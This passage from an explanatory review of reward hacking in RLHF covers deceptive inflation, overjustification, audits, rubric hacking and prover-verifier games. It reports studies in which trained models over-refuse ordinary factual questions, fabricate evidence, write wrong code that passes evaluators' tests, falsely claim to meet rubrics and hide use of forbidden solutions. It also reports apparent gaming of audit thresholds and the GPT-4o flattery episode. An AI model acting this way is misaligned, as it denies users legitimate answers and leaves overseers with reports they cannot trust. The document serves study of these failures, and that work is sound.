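rent = model score − true reward

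capture index = 1 − (gain in true reward / gain in model score)

If training raises the score by 2 and true reward by 1, the capture index is 0.5, so half the gain in score is rent. An index above 1 means true reward fell. A third measure, deadweight loss, is the drop in true reward from its peak to the end of training.

The policies and reward models had 1 to 2 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. "True reward" was the average of two reward models with 8 billion parameters, so this measure also omits any flaws that those evaluators can't detect. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, between 41% and 66% of the gain in score was rent. True reward levelled off instead of collapsing, with a deadweight loss of at most 0.10 standard deviations.

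Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty for this. An exploratory run with a fifth of the usual penalty had a deadweight loss of 0.067, while runs with two and ten times the usual penalty had losses of at most 0.007. The comparison fits the worked example but includes very few runs, and some runs with the usual penalty had larger losses than the one with the weak penalty.

They then tried random audits. In an audit, true reward replaces the model's score, and the policy pays a fine in proportion to any rent above a tolerance. Rarer audits carried larger fines, so the audit rate multiplied by the size of the fine was always 1. Two separate judge models compared the final answers with those of the starting policy:

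| Share of answers audited | Fine | Wins against the starting policy | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 |

Frequent, mild audits worked better than rare, severe ones. The rare, severe audits halved the capture index but hardly improved the answers. Wang and colleagues think this is partly because a few very large fines dominated the updates to the policy.

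They also tried auditing answers on which two reward models disagreed. This won 73.1% of comparisons while auditing about 8% of answers, but each audit improved results about as much as a random audit did. There was a slight sign that the policy had learned to keep its answers just below the audit threshold, but this could be chance. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) gives stronger evidence for targeting audits. In its experiments, a small number of checks by a strong verifier could suppress reward hacking if developers used them where uncaught hacks gained the most. The experiments ran for only 40 training steps, so it isn't clear whether the hacking would have returned.

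The study by Wang and colleagues defined true reward as the auditors' verdict, so the auditors could not be wrong. But an auditor who watched the robot hand through the original camera would approve of hovering no matter how often they checked.

### Effort on unmeasured qualities

Wang and colleagues cite a theoretical counterpart to their capture index from *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026). That paper uses a principal-agent model, in which a principal relies on an agent's work but can measure only part of it. The work has several qualities, and the agent divides a fixed amount of effort among them. More effort on a quality always improves it, but each addition helps less than the last.

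Let w be the value of a quality to the principal and r its weight in the evaluation. Let a, a number between 0 and 1, be the extent to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the principal's own aims. The agent then acts as if the qualities had these weights:

Measured quality: a × r + (1 − a) × w

Unmeasured quality: (1 − a) × w

Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts less effort into unmeasured qualities than would be best for the principal, as long as every quality gets some effort.

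Suppose a coding agent has 100 units of effort to divide between speed, which the evaluation measures, and security, which it doesn't. Both have w = 1, speed has r = 1, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. Total quality is highest, at 14.1, when the agent spends 50 units on each. If a = 0.5, the weights on speed and security are 1 and 0.5, so the agent spends 80 units on speed and 20 on security, and total quality is 13.4. If a = 0.9, it spends 99 on speed and 1 on security, and total quality falls to 10.9.

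Wang and Huang regard reward hacking as a structural result of limited evaluation, whatever the training method. Much of this conclusion follows from their assumptions, because their formula for the weights already makes unmeasured qualities count for less. They acknowledge that the effect shrinks if effort on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one.

They also argue that agents with more tools are harder to evaluate, because the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. If evaluation budgets don't grow as fast, the share of qualities that evaluators measure falls towards zero.

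Wang and Huang are less convincing when they answer a possible objection, that the whole run could be judged with a single score. They reply that one number can measure only one quality, but a single score can reflect every quality that affects it. True return is also a single number, and an agent that maximised it would divide its effort perfectly.

The principal-agent model doesn't represent an evaluator's beliefs. An unmeasured quality earns the agent nothing, whereas the evaluators described by Lang and colleagues guess at what they can't see. The model therefore explains why an agent neglects hidden work, but not why it would attempt a hopeless installation to avoid suspicion.

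### Preferences the evaluators never had

A reward model usually starts out as a language model, and it can keep preferences from that earlier training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. In scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model rated variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model rated variants of "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same comparisons, so the evaluators can't account for the difference.

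To confirm this, Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. The Llama-based models ranked words about achievement higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The underlying language models already differed in the same way. The gap was widest at the start of training and narrowed with more data, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. In reward models based on Qwen, a third family, a gap remained even then.

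Wang and colleagues observed how such differences affect trained policies. Their Qwen-based and Llama-based reward models were trained on the same pool of comparisons and were equally accurate on held-out pairs. Policies trained against the Qwen-based model invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in at least 97% of tests. Policies trained against the Llama-based model learned to avoid answering. One of these policies left 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 21% before training, and typically explained how to look the answer up instead.

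A reward model can also give higher scores to a particular language model's way of writing. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured how typical each answer was of one language model compared with others. This was weakly correlated with the score in all five reward models they tested, with an average correlation of about 0.1 in absolute value and 0.2 to 0.4 for some writing styles. They suspect that the reward models learned this from the preference data, so it may partly reflect what evaluators chose. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models score answers from their own base model slightly higher, even after accounting for the training data.

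Reward models can also exaggerate or reverse people's preferences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as jargon or vagueness. On average, these features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices but +0.36 with a reward model's. This had some basis in the training data. When only one of two answers used a list or similar structure, for example, evaluators had picked it 65.5% of the time.

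### Telling the two gaps apart

When a policy scores well on the reward model but works badly, developers can have people rate a sample of its recent outputs under the same conditions as in training. If these ratings are much lower than the reward model's scores, the reward model is at fault. The spinning hand in the example is such a case, because the evaluator would recognise at once that it is worthless. If the ratings are also high, developers need someone with more information, such as footage from a second camera or an answer key, to check whether the evaluators are wrong too.

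Fixing the reward model's errors requires a better fit and fresh comparisons. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing training into k rounds, each with a newly fitted reward model, adds β × d × ln k to the final quality. With β = 0.25 and d = 4, four rounds would add about 1.4. This estimate assumes that the coefficients stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues did not test. In the example, a few comparisons that include spinning would turn the flawed model into the accurate one and raise the true return at λ = 1 from 2.02 to 2.53.

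No number of these comparisons would correct the evaluators' view of hovering, and collecting more could even lead the robot's developers to make the policy worse. Aouad and colleagues propose a rule that lets a policy move further from the starting model as the data grow, which is reasonable if the evaluators are right. Suppose the developers improve the reward model and then weaken the penalty from 2 to 0.5. The evaluators' ratings rise from 2.71 to 3.59, while true return falls from 2.51 to 1.61. To correct this, the developers would have to show the evaluators what the hand is doing, or work out what the evaluators believe when they see a steady picture and adjust the reward for that belief.

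## Evidence from trained language models

To demonstrate overjustification, an experiment would have to compare two versions of a language model on the same tasks and show that one version's output looks better to the evaluator, that the evaluator judges its merits more accurately, and that it is worse by the true standard.

Suppose an evaluator doubts that a coding agent tests its work. Training on the evaluator's feedback teaches the agent to write long, truthful test reports, which remove the doubts and raise the ratings. If the agent finishes fewer features because it spends time on the reports, it is overjustifying. If it finishes as many as before, the reports are harmless justification. If the reports instead described tests the agent never ran, the higher ratings would come from deceptive inflation.

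The test includes a better appearance, which the formal definition doesn't require, because training would not otherwise favour the behaviour. The more accurate judgment must also concern the same achievement, which rules out cases like the hovering hand. Most experiments measure only some of these conditions, usually because the researchers were studying something else.

### Length and padding

Long answers are probably the best-known side effect of RLHF. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) experimented with three datasets and concluded that RLHF relied to a surprising extent on making answers longer. They questioned whether reward models were learning effectively from preferences.

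A longer answer can earn a higher score for several reasons, and only one of them fits overjustification. If a chatbot gives the correct dose of a medicine, adding the calculation fits, because it lets a doubtful evaluator confirm the dose. The chatbot could also raise its score by adding impressive references that the evaluator never opens and that don't support the dose, or a bulleted summary that the evaluator ignores but the reward model scores highly.

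| Why the longer answer scores higher | Does the evaluator prefer it? | Effect on the evaluator's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Yes | Corrects an estimate that was too low |
| False impressiveness | Yes | Raises the estimate above the true value |
| Reward-model artefact | No | None |

Developers can test whether extra length is an artefact of the reward model by removing the extra text and asking the evaluator to rate the answer again. If the evaluator rates the short version just as highly, the length is an artefact. If the rating drops, someone who knows the correct answer must judge which rating was more accurate. Even text that serves as proof of work counts as overjustification only if it has a drawback, such as taking up the reader's time.

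RLHF lengthens answers, but that doesn't show which of these is happening. Reward models exaggerate some of people's stylistic preferences, so part of the added length is probably an artefact of the reward model.

More recent studies of length often replace the fitted reward model with a rubric, a checklist that an AI grader applies to each answer. The reward is the weighted share of items the answer satisfies. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical and scientific questions. They then gave its answers to three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

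When given the rubric, these judges preferred the trained model's medical answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of the prompts, but without it they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

The likely reason is that a rubric can easily list what an answer should contain, but not every way it can go wrong. Items that require something to be present carried about 90% of the weight. The trained model satisfied 42.5% of them, up from 27.6%, but the share it satisfied of items about avoiding errors and unwanted content fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers grew much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these are correlations, which don't prove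 that the rubric's imbalance caused the decline.

If we treat the rubric score as the apparent return and the judges' overall verdict as the true return, the trained model has a higher apparent return than the untrained one but a lower true return, so the lemma guarantees at least one of the two faults. But the padding doesn't seem to be proof of work. The grader in this run, GPT-OSS-120B, had wrongly rejected only about 3% of the items when it read the untrained model's medical answers, so the extra text could reveal little merit that the grader had missed.

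The rubric did overlook some merits of the untrained model, mainly the concision of its answers. Training removed much of that concision, so the underestimation error may well have fallen, as it does when the cleaning robot skips the unseen kitchen. In that sense the model could meet the formula for overjustification, although its answers didn't help the grader see anything better.

An experiment by Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, supports this reading. They trained the same base model on similar medical questions, rewarding either rubric coverage alone or a combination of coverage and precision. Precision is the share of sentences that are necessary and factually correct. The combined reward is low if either part is low. If an answer covers 80% of the rubric but only four of its ten sentences are necessary and correct, an equally weighted combination gives it 0.53.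 If the model drops five of the other six sentences, precision doubles to 0.8 and the reward also rises to 0.8.

| Reward | Wins against the untrained model, training domain | Wins on HealthBench, an outside medical test |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage only | 10.6% | 22.1% |
| Coverage and precision | 68.0% | 74.1% |

The precision reward also shortened the answers by a factor of 2.6 while coverage stayed about the same, so more than half of the text in the longer answers was unnecessary for satisfying the rubric. The comparison is imperfect because the second model also learned to make fewer factual errors. Another AI model, GPT-5.4, judged quality in these comparisons, though Ryu and colleagues report that the preference over the untrained model also held under different judge prompts.

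Some padding consists of claims about the answer itself. In *OPD Before RL (2026)*, a model in rubric training increasingly claimed that its answers met the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the question asked for. The grader could still give such answers high scores. The researchers flagged 3,082 of them by searching for key phrases and had a model grade them again, removing credit where the supporting text was missing, was only a heading, or just asked for an answer.

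This is the written equivalent of an agent reporting tests it never ran. Such a claim makes the grader's estimate less accurate, unlike the PhD student's account, which was too long but described real work.

### Solutions that are easy to check

The closest experiments to overjustification come from research on legibility, which is how easily a reader can check whether work is correct. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model from the GPT-4 family, the prover, to solve grade-school mathematics problems. A much smaller model, the verifier, judged its solutions. In the main experiments, the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the computing power used for the prover.

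In each round, the researchers first used an answer key to train the verifier to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained the prover to convince the verifier, rewarding it for correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect solutions in its sneaky role. They added the sneaky solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round so that the same trick would no longer work.

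For comparison, OpenAI also trained the prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors then had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

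The helpful prover's solutions stayed as easy to check as the starting model's, but it achieved only half the gain in accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the prover's accuracy at about 60%, compared with about 80% with the full gain, which would mean that the starting model solved about 40%. The prover's 20-point shortfall is the "legibility tax".

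The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately than those of the prover trained only for correctness, but the helpful prover's solutions were correct less often. The experiment doesn't show that its solutions looked better to the contractors. Their accuracy score treats rejecting a correct solution and accepting a wrong one as equal errors, so it doesn't show how many solutions they approved or which error became less common.

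The training signal also differs from the one in RLHF. The prover's reward depended on an answer key as well as the verifier's score, and the researchers deliberately rewarded legibility. Their experiment therefore shows that rewarding legibility can reduce accuracy, but not that training a model only to win approval would have the same effect.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a version closer to RLHF, in which the prover earned reward only for convincing the verifier. They ended each round when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, by which time it was mostly producing wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. The drop generally took longer in later rounds, as training corrected the verifier's mistakes, and some verifiers eventually held up for all 8,000 training steps. In a pilot study that may have had design flaws, human contractors were no better at judging the solutions from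 later rounds. When reward depended only on approval, then, the prover learned to deceive the verifier more readily than to explain its solutions at length.

The legibility tax may also come from requiring the prover to use one text both to work out the answer and to prove it to the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that this made their estimate too pessimistic, and suggested training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution for a reader.

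Kim and Lee tested this idea with smaller models, again on grade-school mathematics. They trained a solver for accuracy, then trained a translator to make the solver's solution convincing to a small verifier without changing the answer.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Trained for correctness only | 57.0% |
| Trained to be correct and checkable at once | 22.3% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |

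The version that combined both jobs had a larger legibility tax than in the original experiment, keeping only about a quarter of the gain in accuracy. With a separate translator, the tax almost disappeared. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check, so they may have avoided the tax without achieving the same legibility. They also point out that the combined version could not reason before it began its proof, which may have caused much of the tax.

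Their translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured during training, so length is a poor measure of how much proof an answer contains. Similarly, the child who has to clean the house could finish the job and then show the parents the result, which takes less time than carrying the broom past them on every trip.

### Wrong answers that win approval

The evidence for deceptive inflation is more direct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people evaluate a model's answers from before and after RLHF on two tasks with known solutions, then compared their verdicts with the correct ones.

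In the first task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,500 to 4,000 words), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, all native English speakers with experience of such tasks, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody told them which version of the model they were judging.

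Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model twice, with a different reward model each time. They fit one reward model to general preferences from users of the Chatbot Arena website, and the other to people's evaluations of answers and arguments like those in the task. They had too few human evaluations of programs to fit a reward model, so they instead rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests available. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had usually written two or three simple tests.

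| Training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

RLHF made the models more convincing, but the share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three cases. The figures in the last column come only from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so they don't reflect a change in which questions were easy.

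On questions about the passage, the trained models supported wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence and with more consistent arguments. The starting model also invented evidence, but it often made no sense. Wrong programs from the trained model often passed every test the evaluators wrote, while those from the starting model typically failed the first one. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, and its error was easy to find.

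The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. An overjustifying coding agent would probably do the reverse and write code or comments that make the program's merits easier to see. Harder-to-read code helped the model here because evaluators who couldn't follow the program had to rely on their own simple tests.

Evaluators spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the results. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on actual correctness instead, the models got more answers right and their mistakes misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to be the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. Both models had only 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators worked under time pressure, so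 the size of the effect may differ for current systems or for evaluators with more time.

An evaluator can also lack information about how the model reached its answer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, gave a language model math problems with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the solutions. A reward model, which saw only the prompt and the response, then picked the best of 16 responses. This raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that admitted to using the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

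Most of the gain in accuracy was probably genuine. The researchers measured how much the model relied on the book by replacing the relevant solution with one to an unrelated problem. Accuracy fell by 18.8 percentage points without selection and 15.0 points with it, so selection didn't make the model rely on the book more.

The result was clearer in a second test, where the model had to fill in "his" or "her" in a sentence about someone with a particular profession, without relying on stereotypes. Selection by the reward model raised the share of stereotypical choices from 56.7% to 72.4%. When the researchers replaced the profession with a neutral word such as "person", that share fell by 7.6 points without selection and by 20.9 points with it. Selection therefore made the answers depend much more on the profession, but the share of responses that acknowledged the profession's influence rose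 only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

Like the robot hand's evaluator, which had a single camera, the reward model can't distinguish an honest solution from a copied one if the words are the same. A model that admits to copying loses reward, so it has no incentive to disclose it.

Evaluators may also have to give feedback too early. Liang and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that give advice, for example to shoppers, and that were trained on ratings collected before anyone could know how the advice had turned out. This training made shoppers more satisfied but reduced how much they benefited from the advice. A shopper who wants a particular feature is pleased to hear that a product has it, and finds out whether this is true only after buying. Because the rating rewards the expectation the chatbot created, some researchers propose collecting feedback later.

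In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had become excessively flattering and agreeable. According to OpenAI, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward signal that had been keeping flattery in check. The update had done well in the company's standard tests and in trials with a small number of users, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

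*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) groups flattery with wordiness as a surface feature that earns approval and is easier to produce than better work. In the GPT-4o episode, the model looked better to users but did worse by the developer's standard. There is no sign that users judged the model's merits more accurately.

It may not be a pure case of deceptive inflation either. A user who believes that their weak business plan is brilliant, because the model said so, has a false belief and overrates the answer. Another user may know that the praise is exaggerated and enjoy it anyway. This user has no false belief, but their thumbs-up still rewards something that OpenAI did not want. Lang and colleagues exclude this second case by assuming that the evaluator's values match the true objective.

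### Measuring the two errors separately

None of these studies reports E+ and E- as such, but the figures from Wen and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Give a correct answer a true return of 1 and a wrong one 0, and let the apparent return be 1 if the evaluator approves the answer and 0 if not. E+ is then the share of all answers that are wrong but approved, and E- the share that are correct but rejected. So

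E+ + E- = error rate

E+ − E- = approval rate − share of correct answers

Adding and subtracting the two equations gives each error. If we treat the share of correct answers as unchanged, the changes after RLHF are approximately:

| Training | Change in E+ | Change in E- |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +8 points | −1 point |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +11 points | +5 points |
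| Programming | +14 points | 0 points |

In all three cases the overestimation error (E+) and approval rose, so each trained model shows deceptive inflation relative to its starting model. The underestimation error fell only with the general reward, and that fall would vanish if the share of correct answers had risen by 2 points. True return also did not clearly fall, so these figures are not evidence of overjustification.

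For AI graders, Mahmoud and colleagues report the two kinds of mistake directly. Before training, they had several graders check the untrained model's answers against the rubric and compared the results with the majority verdict of the three stronger judges. On medical questions, the shares of all rubric items were:

| Grader | Wrongly credited | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% |
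| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% |

If all items count equally, these shares are upper limits on E+ and E-, because a wrongly credited item and a wrongly rejected one can cancel within the same answer. They also limit how far overjustification can lower the true score, since the loss must be less than the reference policy's underestimation error if E+ does not rise. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, a model that relied only on honest explanation could therefore get a higher grade than the untrained model only if its true rubric score fell by less than 6.8 points. With Qwen3-30B-A3B the limit is 1 point, because this grader rarely rejects items that deserve credit.

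Deception is not limited in this way, and it increased during training when the grader was weak. Mahmoud and colleagues examined the items that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. On medical questions, the share of these credits that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% at the start of training to 65% later. On scientific questions, it rose from 63% to 75%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The weak grader typically gave credit when an answer contained only part of what the item required, merely implied the required statement, or mentioned a related but different point.

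Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, observed the same divergence on questions outside the training set. On medical questions, the score from GPT-4o-mini, the grader used in training, kept rising to 72%, while the score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Yang and colleagues suggest that unchanging rubrics encourage templated answers, since a model can meet a criterion such as "well-organised" on every question by opening with a tidy summary. Randomly omitting about half of the rubric at each training step raised the stronger judge's average late-training score by 2 points on medical questions and 7 on scientific ones.

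Their scientific results also suggest that the training judge rarely underestimated answers late in training without dropout. Its score was 37.2 points above the stronger judge's, and it had wrongly credited 37.3% of the items. If the items count about equally, it can have wrongly rejected almost none, because wrong rejections would have narrowed the gap. In the data from Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini wrongly rejected 4.4% of items in an untrained model's answers to scientific questions. The comparison is loose because the models and test questions differ, but it suggests that underestimation could have fallen by only a few points, while overestimation was many times larger.

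Measuring both errors properly is harder than it looks from these estimates. RLHF usually collects comparisons, which leave an unknown constant in the apparent returns, and here that constant can no longer be ignored. Suppose two answers have true returns of 4 and 0, and comparisons show only that the evaluator rates them equally. If the evaluator rates both at 4, the first is rated correctly and the second has an E+ of 4. If the evaluator rates both at 0, the first has an E- of 4 and the second is rated correctly. Researchers need ratings on the same absolute scale as the true return to tell these cases apart.

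They also need evaluators' actual beliefs, since an evaluator may answer "correct" whether guessing or certain. Wen and colleagues asked for confidence in steps of 25%, but their payment scheme rewarded evaluators for overstating it. In the programming task, someone who thought a program was 60% likely to work would earn on average $5.80 for claiming to be certain, $3.20 for claiming 75% confidence and $2 for admitting that they were unsure. Wen and colleagues therefore warn against treating the answers as true probabilities. A payment rule under which evaluators earn the most on average by reporting their honest probability would avoid this problem.

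Choosing a true standard is also difficult, because tests with an answer key don't measure the time that overjustification usually wastes. A correct answer gets full marks whether its proof takes one line or ten pages, so a model could waste a great deal of its readers' time without lowering its score. In the NumPy example, a test that only checked whether NumPy was installed would have rated verbose logging as highly as default logging. To detect the loss, the test would also have to deduct points for the time it takes to read the report, and limit the agent's time so that working on reports leaves less time for other work.

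## Suspicion, proof and whether the cost is worth paying

An agent gains from proving the merits of its work only if the evaluator would otherwise doubt them. Whether training favours concealment or putting extra effort into proof therefore depends largely on what evaluators assume about what they can't see.

### The value of silence

Suppose an evaluator gives a rating of 3 to any run that shows no result, and the agent must give up 1 point to prove a result. The agent then gains by proving results worth more than 4. For results worth between 3 and 4, the evaluator's rating is too low, but proof would raise it by less than the point the agent gives up. Results worth less than 3 get a higher rating if the agent hides them.

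If the evaluator becomes more trusting and rates silence at 6, the agent gains from proof only when the result is above 7, and gains from concealment whenever it is below 6. If the evaluator becomes suspicious and rates silence at 0, the agent gains from proving anything above 1, and only harmful results are worth hiding. A more trusting evaluator therefore gives the agent more reason to conceal results and less reason to prove them. Similar comparisons produce the switching points in the installation examples, where the NumPy agent proves its success when trust is below 30% and the CUDA agent shows its errors when suspicion is above 83%.

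Filan concluded that overjustification is a drawback people accept because deception is possible. If an evaluator thinks the agent might be hiding something, the agent has a reason to prove that it isn't, and nobody would need that proof if no agents were deceptive. Emmons agreed that overjustification can be seen as a tax on caution, and added that the caution isn't necessarily irrational.

The CUDA example supports this reading. With a 10% chance of success and a 90% suspicious evaluator, the agent attempts the installation, which loses 3.5 compared with stopping. If the agent could not hide errors, and the evaluator knew this, a log showing only the drivers would have to mean that the agent had stopped. The evaluator would then correctly rate stopping at 1. Attempting the installation is still rated −2.5, so training would favour stopping and the loss would disappear. The entire loss therefore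 comes from the possibility of hiding errors, even though this agent hides none.

In the NumPy example, the sceptic suspects that the agent did nothing, not that it hid a failure. If the agent had to attempt the installation, a silent log would mean the installation had succeeded, and default logging would score 3 to verbose logging's 2.5. So the tax applies whenever worse behaviour could look the same as good behaviour, whether or not the worse behaviour is deceptive.

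Emmons told Filan that spending effort on disclosure can also help an agent learn what people want. An untrained agent may not know which actions are harmful, and if it acts where people can't see, it may have to show them what it did before they can give it correct feedback. Later gains can make up for this effort. Suppose verbose logging lowers the payoff by 0.5 per run over 1,000 training runs, or 500 in total, and the feedback lets developers train an agent that uses default logging instead of one that stops. If this agent's payoff is 2 higher per run, it makes up the loss after 250 runs.

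Naive RLHF gets no benefit from this investment because it never stops the display. As Emmons explained, it in effect ranks whole trajectories by the evaluator's estimates and picks the top one, so it can't pick a trajectory whose merits the evaluator never sees, however good it is.

### Whether correct expectations help

Filan noted that an evaluator can't just decide to have accurate expectations, because the expectations change the agent that training produces. If the evaluator thinks the agent is 80% likely to be deceptive, training produces an agent that overjustifies, and the evaluator was too suspicious. If they think it is 1% likely, training produces a deceptive agent, and they were too trusting. To be accurate, they would need a belief that leads training to produce an agent matching it.

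The payoffs in Lang and colleagues' NumPy example are enough to calculate which beliefs meet this condition, though the paper doesn't do so. Suppose the agent starts with default logging, and the evaluator learns that silent logs always mean success. The evaluator's trust is then 100%, and they correctly rate default logging at 3. But they would rate stopping at 6, so further training makes the agent stop.

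Eventually the evaluator checks some computers, finds no NumPy, and lowers their trust to 0%. The apparent return is now 1 for stopping, 0.5 for default logging and 2.5 for verbose logging, so training switches the agent to verbose logging. After that there are no more silent logs, and the evaluator will see nothing that contradicts their distrust.

| What the evaluator thinks a silent log means | What training favours | What silent logs then mean | Does the belief hold up? |
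|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy is installed | Stop after Python | The agent stopped | No |
| The agent stopped | Verbose logging | Silent logs no longer occur | Yes |

Beliefs between these extremes don't add another stable outcome. Above 30% trust the agent stops, so the correct trust would be 0%. Below 30% it uses verbose logging, and any level of trust in that range is consistent with its behavior. At exactly 30% the agent might alternate between stopping and verbose logging, but every silent log would still come from stopping. RLHF doesn't select default logging, the best policy, at any level of trust.

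Correct expectations therefore reduce the loss in this example from 2 to 0.5, but they replace deceptive inflation with overjustification. To form these expectations, the evaluator needs to know what a silent log would mean if one appeared, rather than how often agents deceive, and may never find out.

By the same reasoning, installing CUDA openly is the only stable outcome. If the agent hides errors, every silent log is a hidden failure, so suspicion rises to 100% and hiding no longer benefits the agent. Installing openly is ideal if the installation has even odds of success, but it loses 3.5 if the installation succeeds only one time in ten.

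More generally, an evaluator with correct expectations about the trained policy estimates its average return correctly. But if that policy isn't the best one, the evaluator must be underrating the best policy, since otherwise the best policy would look better than the trained one and training would favour it.

Emmons and his coauthors also considered "strategically choosing B", which means choosing how to interpret observations based on the effect on the agent rather than on accuracy. Emmons told Filan that if you are too paranoid, the robot has to spend all its time showing you that it isn't destroying your house, but if you aren't paranoid enough, it might learn that you want your house destroyed.

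In the NumPy example, the best strategic choice is any trust below 30%, which gives a true return of 2.5 instead of 1. In the CUDA example with poor odds, the best choice is suspicion above 83%, which gives −2.5 instead of −3.4. Neither choice reaches the best policy. Suspicion isn't always the better strategy. In the building with the dangerous unseen room, an optimist gets the best policy, while a pessimist takes a detour that lowers the return.

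Example D.4 by Lang and colleagues, the case with three actions where no choice rule helps, shows that the limit doesn't come from how evaluators form beliefs. Suppose the result of action a is worth 0, the result of b is worth 5, and the usual result of c is worth 10. The results of b and c usually look the same, but c produces the result of a 10% of the time, so c is worth 9 on average.

| Score RLHF learns for the shared appearance of b and c | Action that training favours | Loss compared with c |
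|---|---|---|
| Higher than for a | b | 4 |
| Lower than for a | a | 9 |
| The same as for a | None, all three tie | Depends on the tie |

Action c sometimes produces one appearance and sometimes another, while two other actions each produce one of these every time. The learned score for c is the average of the scores for those two actions, so it can't be higher than both. Default logging loses to stopping for a similar reason. Changing how much an evaluator likes each appearance doesn't change which action produces it more reliably.

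### Costly signals

Economists have studied similar problems since the 1970s. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) analysed job applicants who know more about their ability than employers do. Autor's MIT lecture notes, *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, give a simple example. Able workers produce 2 and others produce 1, whatever their schooling. A year of school costs able workers 0.5 and others 1, perhaps because able students find studying easier.

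Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with slightly more than one year of schooling and 1 to everyone else. Able workers gain 1 in wages at a cost of slightly more than 0.5, so they go to school. Schooling costs the others slightly more than 1, so they don't go. Employers find that educated workers produce 2, which confirms their belief.

If half the workers are able and nobody goes to school, employers pay everyone the average of 1.5. With schooling, able workers get slightly less than 1.5 after costs, and the others get 1. Output doesn't change, so the schooling is a pure loss. Autor concludes more generally that a free market can produce too much information, because people may gain from disclosures that aren't worth their cost to society.

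The sceptic and the NumPy agent are in much the same position. The report adds nothing to the installation but raises the agent's rating, and the agent keeps producing it because the evaluator is distrustful. However, schooling and the report convince people for different reasons. Someone less able could also go to school and doesn't only because it costs them too much, whereas an agent that hasn't installed NumPy cannot produce the report at all. The report is therefore evidence in the strict sense, which makes the NumPy example closer to another group of economic models.

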